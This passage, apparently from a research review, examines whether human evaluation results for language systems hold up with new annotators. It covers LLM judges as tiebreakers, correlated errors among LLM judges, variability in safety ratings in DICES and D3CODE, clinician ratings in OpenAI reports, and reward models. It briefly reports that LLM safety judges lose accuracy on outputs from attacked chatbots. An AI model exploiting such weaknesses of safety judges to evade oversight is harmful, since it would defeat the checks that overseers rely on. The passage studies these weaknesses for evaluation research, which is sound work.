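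The models' results were most decisive for August and colleagues' scientific definitions, where they were closer to the original annotators' results than to the rerun's. The models marked 25, 35 and 85 per cent of the three systems' definitions as wrong, counting only errors that both models found. The original annotators had marked 16, 33 and 67 per cent, while the rerun's figures were all between 51 and 57. With only three systems, the models could have matched the original order by chance, but they also reproduced the large gap between the worst system and the other two.

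On Gu and colleagues' summaries, the models favored the same system as the original evaluation, but only narrowly, with average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35. With at most 67 pairs of summaries to compare, that gap is roughly one more win than loss per model, and a few random replacements for unreadable answers could have reversed it. The original gap was 0.19, the Dublin rerun's was 0.06, and the Bielefeld rerun's was 0.03 in the other direction. The models' result is therefore closer to both reruns than to the original, even though the models and the Bielefeld rerun favored different systems.

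The researchers who ran these two reruns were also cautious. Mille and Lorandi (*ReproHum #0729-04*, 2025) reproduced the original order in Dublin. They still saw signs of low reproducibility because the scores had changed a lot and their annotators agreed little, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from two systems and one rating. Junker (2025), in a report with the same title, attributed the different result in Bielefeld to the experimental setup, the subject area and the summaries themselves.

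The models could not settle the conflict over Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences. Their results matched the original on one more pair than the rerun, but their scores were closer to the rerun's (a CV* of 16 against 34). They ranked the paraphrasing system second, while the original had ranked it first and the rerun last. Belz and colleagues suggest that neither human evaluation may be accurate. The models scored Reif and colleagues' own method, augmented zero-shot, 20 points above plain zero-shot, and both groups of annotators also put it well ahead.

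### What the high correlations measure

A judge that cannot tell any two systems apart could almost exactly reproduce the models' correlations for Feng and colleagues' meeting summaries, even though those correlations look like the strongest evidence for the method. Nine groups of models all reached at least 0.89 with the original, but one of the seven sources is a human-written summary, which the original annotators scored far above the rest. A judge that recognised human writing and gave all six systems the same lower score would have a correlation of 0.95 with the original, 0.94 with the supporting Prague rerun and 0.01 with the dissenting Bielefeld one.

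It also weakens the case for a coding error in Bielefeld. The near-zero correlations all arise because Bielefeld's annotators gave the human summaries an average score close to the mean of all seven sources, while eleven other evaluations put human summaries far ahead.

The models do less well when measured by the number of pairs kept. The nine groups kept between 13 and 15 of the 21 original pairs, compared with 12 in the Bielefeld rerun and 18 in Prague. Among the five versions of PGN, the basic summariser that the paper set out to improve, the groups kept only two to four of the ten pairs.

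This experiment allows a better test because Lango and colleagues reran it three more times with new people. All their panels ranked the human summaries first and HMNet second, as the models did, so the models' ranking was probably right on those points and Bielefeld's wrong. But people ranked plain PGN last or joint last in the original and in all five reruns, including Bielefeld's, while none of the nine groups of models ranked it last. Every group of models ranked it above the version with all the additions, reversing the paper's most important comparison. Anyone who trusted the models to settle the disagreement because of their high correlations would have accepted a result that six groups of people contradicted.

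The gaps between versions of PGN are small, so the models' errors in comparing them may also be small. But the models' correlation with the original evaluation is almost no evidence of how well they compare similar systems, and reruns conflict most often on those comparisons.

### Why several models are not several witnesses

Belz and colleagues' reasoning depends on how independent the models' judgments are. Any two of the nine groups for the meeting summaries share at least two of their four models, so some of the agreement between groups comes from the shared models. Different models also make similar mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

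A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Adding more models would barely help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Human annotators share errors too, but Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth four to six independent ones.

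Using better models as judges does not solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, while three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4. The leading models were right much more often, but they tended to make their mistakes together. Adding five judges from small models to six from leading models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

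These studies count errors on single items, whereas the tiebreaker averages over many items before comparing systems. Averaging cancels out mistakes that favour one system on one item and its rival on the next, but not a bias the models share, such as one towards longer texts. A shared bias of this kind could make every model rank the same wrong system higher.

The models may also have been trained on the material. The original papers were public years before the reruns, so they are more likely to be in the training data. A model would have difficulty reciting a published table, since the prompts that Huidrom and Belz print identify texts only by a letter or number. It could more easily recognise a human-written summary from a public dataset, which would be enough to produce the correlations for the meeting summaries. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis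 and colleagues (2026) found that models had memorised well-known court cases, and therefore used only recent ones.

### Consistent judges and human opinion

In the same legal study, three senior law students and three leading models rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but cannot replace the students.

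Part of the weak correlation comes from the students' ratings. Nearly all their scores were near the top of the scale and 87 per cent of the time were within a point of each other, so alpha is low and a judge has little variation to match. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three students. The students and the models ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study is therefore good evidence that models can agree with each other without agreeing with people on single items, but it does not show that models rank systems badly.

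In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small model and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. Scores from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, close relatives of two models in Huidrom and Belz's small-model group, correlated with the human average at 0.28 and 0.34. Noisy annotators cannot explain these low correlations. Each model gave exactly the same score on all three attempts for more than 90 per cent of the answers, so repeating a prompt, as Huidrom and Belz did three times, adds little evidence.

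Evidence for LLM judges is stronger when they rank whole systems that differ clearly. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours judging six current models on business decisions. A single LLM judge ranked all six in the same order as the experts, and its scores correlated better with individual experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. *EuroExec* attributes this higher correlation partly to the judge exaggerating differences between systems, since its average scores ran from 2.72 to 4.54 and the experts' only from 3.04 to 4.14. Spreading scores out evenly would not change a correlation, but a judge that separates systems more sharply and varies less from item to item will correlate better with almost anyone, even if it does not represent the range of expert opinion.

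Models also match human annotators more easily when the annotators agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 models matched annotators about as well as annotators matched each other, on data where the human kappa was 0.80. Human agreement is seldom that high in experiments with conflicting reruns.

Huidrom and Belz suggest that models' ratings may be closer to the opinion of the whole population than a small panel's are, because models are trained on text by many people. But a large body of writing is not a representative sample of readers, and nobody has defined which population it would represent. If Tilburg's annotators really liked plain template reports, the models' low ratings show at most that other readers might disagree. The models' ratings are more relevant to factual errors, as in August and colleagues' definitions, but a specialist could check the disputed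 definitions directly.

### What a third human run would add

A third run with new annotators also has limits. When two runs conflict, the third decides the majority, so if each run orders a pair of systems correctly with probability q, the majority is also right with probability q. The second-batch reruns agreed with the originals on 76 per cent of pairs. If all pairs were equally difficult and errors were independent, q would be about 86 per cent, because q² + (1 − q)² = 0.76. Disputed pairs are probably harder than average, so a third run would settle them less reliably.

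Researchers can choose the people on a new human panel, which allows a comparison between annotator pools that language models cannot supply. A new panel from the original pool would provide the baseline that most reruns lack. If it agreed with the original panel while a new panel from the other pool repeated that pool's result, both results could be valid, each for its own pool.

A third run should also be larger than the first two if the gap is small, as it is between Gu and colleagues' two systems.

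Language models are more useful before anyone pays for another human rerun. They cost little, and a large disagreement between their judgments and the human results is a good reason to check the original and both reruns for swapped labels or a faulty script. Researchers could learn how far to trust the models beyond that by running the same comparison on experiments whose human reruns all agree, and counting how often the models reproduce the order of systems with similar scores.

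## Repeated ratings of preference and safety data

The coordinated reruns mostly tested whether texts were fluent, informative or faithful to a source. Chatbot developers also use human ratings to decide which answers a model should learn to give, and to report how often its answers are unsafe. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun a safety evaluation with new annotators judging the same outputs. The closest evidence comes from two reruns on related criteria, a set of preferences that the same people labelled in two ways, and safety datasets with dozens of annotators per item.

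### Two reruns on related criteria

Gabriel and colleagues' systems generated a statement about what the writer of a news headline intended. Annotators judged whether each statement was socially acceptable. The 42 annotators in the rerun were stricter than the original annotators with all three systems. The table shows the share of statements that annotators found unacceptable, converted from the percentages in Belz and Thomson's 2024 overview.

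| System | Original | Rerun | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 24.7% | 31.3% | 6.6 |
| T5-large | 25.3% | 31.7% | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 25.3% | 34.7% | 9.4 |

The three systems' original scores were within 0.7 points of one another, so there was almost no ranking to confirm. The change in the overall level of the scores matters more, because a company that refused to release any system with more than 30 per cent unacceptable statements would have passed all three using the original annotators' ratings and rejected all three using the new ones.

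Because CV* divides by the mean, it also depends on which share a team reports. CV* is 10.5 for the share of acceptable statements and 25.6 for the share of unacceptable ones, although both shares come from the same answers. Safety reports usually give the share of bad outputs.

The other related case is DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic text. Liu and colleagues' annotators judged both toxicity and fluency, but ReproHum reran only the fluency experiment. Each rerun confirmed two of the four findings. The reruns did not test whether new annotators would find its output less toxic.

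### One set of preferences in two formats

Developers usually collect preferences by showing annotators two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether this format gives more reliable data than rating each response separately. They used 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators, 33 students on a graduate computer science course, had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality".

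Two students judged each pair of responses, each using both formats at different times. In one format they rated every response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Agreement between students was moderate in both formats. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev also converted the ratings into preferences so that the two formats could be compared directly.

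| Comparison | Same preference | Opposite preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two students, preferences inferred from ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One student's choice against their own ratings | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

A student's choice matched their own ratings only slightly more often than it matched another student's choice, though outright reversals were rarer. Some of the mismatch comes from ties, since a student can rate two responses 4 and still prefer one when forced to choose. Ties cannot explain the 12 per cent of cases in which the student's two answers favoured different responses.

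Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the items, because students disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. The correlation between how much they disagreed about a pair in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The overlap between the most disputed pairs was 0.25, where 1 is complete overlap and chance alone would produce about 0.11 to 0.15.

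To support this conclusion, the study would also have to measure how much disagreement on each pair varies when the same students repeat the task in the same format. It would vary a good deal, because with two students per pair, the disagreement is a single difference between two answers. Some pairs may therefore be much harder than others without producing a high correlation. The study does show that a preference label depends on how the annotator was asked, and that choosing between responses is not clearly more reliable than rating them.

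The study cannot show how much its results depend on the annotators, because it had no second group of people. It compared the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers inferred the models' preferences from the probability they assigned to each response, the models mostly agreed strongly with each other and only moderately with the students.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that removing the most disputed items, about a tenth of the data, raised kappa to 0.70 or more. They take this as a sign that the remaining labels are high quality. But removing disagreements always raises agreement among the original annotators, and only new annotators could show whether the remaining labels are more repeatable.

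### Safety ratings from more than a hundred people

DICES, the conversation dataset behind some of the resampling studies, shows how much safety ratings vary when many people judge the same material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into saying something unsafe. In the main set of 350 conversations, 123 annotators in the United States each rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The team removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

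The annotators answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" meant that the annotator had rated the conversation unsafe, so a cautious annotator had 16 chances to flag it. Of the 36,400 overall ratings that remained, just over 60 per cent were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34 per cent of cases. They labelled 30 per cent of conversations unsafe that the majority labelled safe, and 4 per cent safe that the majority labelled unsafe. The share of unsafe conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the experts' labels than by the majority's. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels are the better guide to whether a reply breaks the rules, but they don't show how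 the public would react to it.

The crowd's average ratings were very stable between random halves of the annotators. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, randomly split 112 of the annotators into two halves, and the halves' average ratings of the conversations correlated at 0.95. The average of three random annotators correlated with the full average at only 0.72, and the median correlation for a single annotator was 0.51.

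These figures make it possible to estimate what would happen if two ordinary panels rated the conversations. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of *k* people as

r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the typical correlation between two individuals. A correlation of 0.95 between halves of 56 people implies that r₁ is about 0.25.

| Annotators in each panel | Expected correlation between panels |
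|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 56 | 0.95 |

So if a new panel repeated a safety evaluation with three annotators per conversation, it would identify rather different conversations as the worst. The chatbot's average score across all 350 conversations would vary less, because disagreements about single conversations partly cancel out. But an annotator's general strictness would not cancel out, which is why Pandita and colleagues needed more ratings once they tracked annotators across items.

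As with any resampling, these correlations apply only to panels from the same population.

### How much groups differ

In one DICES exchange, a person mentioned looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70 per cent of the 23 Black annotators called this reply unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white annotators. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose the exchange as an illustration, so it is not typical.

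Across all the data, the team found no substantial difference by race or ethnicity alone after holding age, gender and other factors constant. Some combinations of race and gender did differ. For example, South Asian women flagged more conversations than white annotators, and East Asian women flagged fewer. Severity had the largest effect on Indigenous annotators, whose estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe was 20 per cent for benign conversations and 53 per cent for extreme ones, compared with a difference of 11 points for white annotators. Only ten annotators were Indigenous, so a different ten could give very different results. The paper's findings on age are inconsistent. In one passage, greater age is associated with fewer "safe" ratings, but in the discussion, younger annotators are said to flag more.

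Differences between individuals mattered at least as much as differences between demographic groups. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each annotator's ratings followed GPT-4's, and found that this often varied as much among people of the same race and gender as across the whole pool. Balancing a panel by demographic group is therefore useful, but the panel still needs enough people.

The wider DICES project also contains something close to a rerun. A panel of 96 people in the United States and India rated 990 other conversations, and then a second panel of 96, including 13 people from the first, rated them again. The second round balanced raters from the two countries for each conversation, so the mix of annotators changed as well as the individuals. Homan and colleagues combined both rounds in one statistical model and focused on comparing them with the later set of 350 conversations.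 A direct comparison of the two rounds would show how much a chatbot's unsafe rate changes between panels of this size.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers far more countries, with fewer ratings per item. Its 4,309 participants, in 21 countries, rated how offensive social media comments were. The countries form eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The comments were all in English, and the team chose many because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

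Annotators agreed little even with others from their own region. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between regions. The difference was statistically significant for several regions, including North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, but most of the disagreement would remain if every annotator came from the same region.

Davani and colleagues also list comments whose overall label was offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. One, about transgender athletes, was labelled offensive in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian regions. These splits are weaker evidence of regional differences than they appear, because chance can also produce them. Suppose that exactly half the people in every region would call a comment offensive. With three annotators per region, each regional majority would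 be equally likely to go either way, and the eight regions would split four to four 27 per cent of the time. A dataset of thousands of contested comments would contain many such splits even if the regions had identical views.

### Whether groups disagree about which system is safer

DICES and D3CODE show that a different pool of annotators can change the overall level of concern and which items cause it. Neither dataset can show whether a different pool would rank two chatbots differently, because DICES covers only one chatbot and people wrote the comments in D3CODE.

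The ranking can change if two pools object to different things and the systems differ in how often they do those things. A uniformly stricter pool would not change it. Movva and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 objected to different things. Most annotators called 27 conversations unsafe that GPT-4 rated as safe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. GPT-4 called another 21 unsafe that most annotators accepted. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to object to a hateful one.

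Suppose one chatbot gives this kind of advice in 12 of 100 conversations and stereotypes people in 4, while a second gives the advice in 5 and stereotypes people in 9. A pool of annotators that objects only to the advice would find the second chatbot safer, while a pool that objects only to stereotypes would find the first safer.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), from the recruitment company Prolific, is the largest study comparing many systems across demographic groups. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and said which was better overall and on four separate qualities. The study covered 28 models, most since replaced by newer ones. Rankings by age group differed from the overall ranking by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral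 Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of these shifts must be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the groups were of similar size on all three measures, so chance should have shifted the rankings by similar amounts. The figure for ethnicity is therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, which suggests that the age difference is mostly real. The limit is rough because the statistical model may smooth the three measures by different amounts. The reason for the age difference is less clear, since participants chose their own topics, and older and younger people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things.

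People were least able to distinguish the chatbots on safety. They rated the two chatbots equal on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65 per cent of comparisons, but only 10 per cent ended in a tie when they chose an overall winner. That leaves an average of about 22 clear safety judgements for each pair of models, compared with 57 for the overall choice. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models were similarly safe or ordinary conversations seldom tested safety. A safety ranking from data like these would therefore be based on a minority of the comparisons, even with thousands of participants.

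*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures the probability that two different groups of voters prefer opposite models in a given pair. This is more direct than average changes in rank, which do not show how often two groups would choose different models. Applied to safety ratings of the same outputs, the measure would be the equivalent of the pairwise rank agreement used for reruns.

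### What developers have published

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on judgements from about 40 contractors. In one of the earliest and best-known developer checks with new annotators, a second group then judged the model's outputs (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*). The new annotators came from the same suppliers but had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

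Agreement was 73 per cent among the annotators who had supplied training data and 77 per cent among the held-out group. This did test whether the preference held beyond the people who had shaped the model, but the test was easy because the two groups were similar and the difference between the models was large. The result provides little evidence about close comparisons or about safety in particular.

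OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a more recent claim about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The table lists their findings alongside the results of OpenAI's automated tests.

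| Topic | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, by clinicians | Compliant responses, new GPT-5 against previous GPT-5, by automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 92% against 27% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (n = 630) | 91% against 77% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (n = 507) | 97% against 50% |

More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, but their work also included writing model answers and giving general advice. OpenAI does not state how many of them rated responses or how many people rated each response. The raters agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not mention a second panel repeating the ratings.

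That level of agreement is hard to judge without knowing how common undesired responses were. If half of the responses were undesired, the figures correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate. If only a fifth were, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, because two clinicians who accept most responses will often agree by chance.

The missing rates also make the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose the 677 responses on severe symptoms were split equally between the two models. If 40 per cent of GPT-4o's were undesired, a 39 per cent reduction would be far too large to attribute to chance in which responses were sampled. If only 10 per cent were, it would fall just short of statistical significance. A stricter panel would also change the size of the reduction. If GPT-4o's rate was 40 per cent and new clinicians also objected to one in ten of the responses that the first panel accepted,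 they would find 46 per cent undesired for GPT-4o and 32 per cent for GPT-5, a reduction of about 30 per cent instead of 39.

The direction would be the same in all these cases, and random mistakes by clinicians would tend to make a real improvement look smaller. The claim that the new model did better than GPT-4o is therefore fairly reliable, particularly since it held on all three topics, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

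The automated tests are weaker support than they appear because they compare the new model with the previous GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI also does not report how often the automated test and the clinicians agreed about the same response.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with 4o. The later figure of 39 per cent is for an updated model, so it is not a repeat of that measurement.

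A third kind of claim is that a change made no difference. In a post on recognising risks that emerge gradually over a conversation, OpenAI reports that in everyday chats there was "no meaningful user preference" between responses with and without a new safety feature. Such a result is convincing only if the test was large enough to detect a preference, which can require more than a thousand judgements by Lee's formula.

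### The case for trusting developers' ratings

Developers can argue that academic reruns are a poor guide to their own evaluations. Many of the original studies used two to four annotators with little training, whereas a large company can employ many trained people, monitor their work and measure the same behaviour repeatedly. These are real advantages, and OpenAI's figures from clinicians, automated tests and live traffic all suggest improvement.

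The published details don't show how far the advantages apply. A pool of 170 people makes an average more stable only if many of them rate the responses in question. Training makes annotators apply a company's guidelines more consistently, which can raise agreement within the pool without bringing its ratings closer to anyone else's views, as the gap between experts and the crowd in DICES suggests. OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Repeated measurements of this kind can track progress but cannot separate changes in the model from changes in the annotators.

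A second panel does not have to be expensive. New clinicians could re-rate just 200 of the 1,800 responses. If they disagreed with the first panel about as often as its members disagreed with each other, the comparison would measure the difference in strictness between the panels to within about seven percentage points. OpenAI could draw the clinicians from its existing network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists.

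### From human labels to reward models

Human ratings matter beyond the evaluation itself because developers train models on them. A reward model is a model that learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It gives each response a score *r*, usually so that the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

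Random mistakes by annotators weaken this signal without reversing it. Suppose careful people prefer A 90 per cent of the time and each label has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. (Two annotators with that error rate would agree on about 74 per cent of clear-cut cases, roughly the level in OpenAI's studies.) The labels would then favour A 78 per cent of the time, and the difference in reward would shrink from 2.2 to 1.3. Given enough data, A would still get the higher score.

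A tendency shared across the pool does more harm. If 55 per cent of annotators prefer confident answers to cautious ones, the reward model will score confidence slightly higher. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the preference of a narrow majority can become the chatbot's usual behaviour. Another pool that split 45 to 55 could produce a chatbot with the opposite habit. This example is hypothetical, but earlier research that Petrova and colleagues cite found that assertive wording biases human feedback and that people give factual errors too little weight.

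Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new annotators. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6 per cent of the time for the left-out group and 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. The drop was small, but all five groups came from one pool with the same screening and instructions.

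In a 2024 rerun, Sasidharan Nair and colleagues had new annotators relabel the sentiment of an entire training set of 1,348 texts that mixed Malayalam and English. The number labelled "mixed feelings" rose from 70 to 144, and the number labelled as not Malayalam fell from 177 to 89. At least 12 per cent of the texts must have changed label to produce the new totals.

The team then trained two kinds of classifier on the old and new labels. For logistic regression, the simpler one, scores had a mean CV* of 47.7 between the two sets of labels, compared with 7.7 when the team only rebuilt the original classifier. For BERT, a neural network, the two figures were close, at 24.1 and 22.7. BERT still beat logistic regression on both overall averages. Relabelling thus affected the classifiers' scores more than their ranking, much as in the reruns of human evaluations. The new labels changed the test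 data as well as the training data, so it is unclear how much the classifiers' behaviour changed.

Sentiment classifiers are far simpler than chatbots. A direct test would be to have a second pool of annotators label the same preference pairs, train a second reward model and chatbot on their labels, and compare the two chatbots' behavior.

### From human labels to LLM judges

Developers also use human labels to decide whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace annotators. Errors in those labels distort the judge's score. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge will appear to be 85 per cent accurate. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time will score 78 per cent if its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', but it can score higher than the perfect judge if it makes the same mistakes they do.

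The DICES figures show how the size of the reference panel affects such a test. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average of 112 people at about 0.6, higher than most individuals' ratings did but lower than the average of three people's ratings. Random halves of the pool agreed closely enough for Movva and colleagues to conclude that GPT-4's departures from the average were not just noise in the human ratings. They could not have concluded this with only three annotators, because even a judge that exactly reproduced the whole pool's opinion would correlate with a panel of three at only about 0.7.

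An overall rate can hide disagreements like the one over advice and stereotypes. GPT-4 missed 27 conversations that most people called unsafe and flagged 21 that most people accepted, so its total of unsafe conversations differs from theirs by only six, or under two percentage points.

LLM judges that pass one test may fail on other material. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked LLM safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels of responses to attacks on chatbots. The judges' accuracy often fell nearly to chance because the attacked models write differently and the attacks distort their output. The fault lies with the judges rather than the human labels, but it means that a developer has to collect new human labels for each new kind of model and attack. Each set of labels has its own annotators, and a judge adjusted to match them will be as strict as they were on every response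 it rates afterwards.

### Which claims are most exposed

Whether new annotators would overturn a claim depends on the size of the difference, how clear the criterion is, and whether the claim compares systems or reports a rate for a single system. The table applies these factors to some typical claims, ordered from least to most likely to be overturned.

| Claim | Example | Likely effect of a new pool |
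|---|---|---|
| Large difference on a clear criterion | One chatbot gives a crisis line's number far more often than another | Little change |
| Large difference on a contested criterion | Clinicians find 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses | Same direction, different size |
| Small difference on a contested criterion | One leading model is slightly more trustworthy than another | May reverse |
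| Absolute rate on a contested criterion | A given percentage of responses is unsafe | Changes directly with strictness |

There is no rerun of a safety claim to test this order. It is based on the differences in level described above and on reruns of text-quality evaluations, in which about three in four pairs of systems kept their relative ranking. Many of the pairs that did not keep it had similar scores.

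Absolute rates hold up least well with new annotators because nothing cancels out differences in how strict the annotators are. New annotators raised the share of unacceptable statements by 6 to 9 points in Gabriel and colleagues' study, and the choice between experts and the crowd changed DICES's unsafe rate by 26 points. Clear criteria reduce the problem, since people can check whether a response contains a phone number more easily than whether it is harmful. The rate also depends on how the team chose the prompts. OpenAI says its error rates come from deliberately difficult cases and do not represent ordinary use.

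A rate is easier to interpret if the same annotators also judge an older system whose outputs stay fixed. In Gabriel and colleagues' study, the share of outputs rated unacceptable rose by more than six points for both T5 systems with the new annotators, but the gap between the systems narrowed only from 0.6 points to 0.4. If a developer included the same old responses in every evaluation, readers could see how much stricter or more lenient each new panel was.
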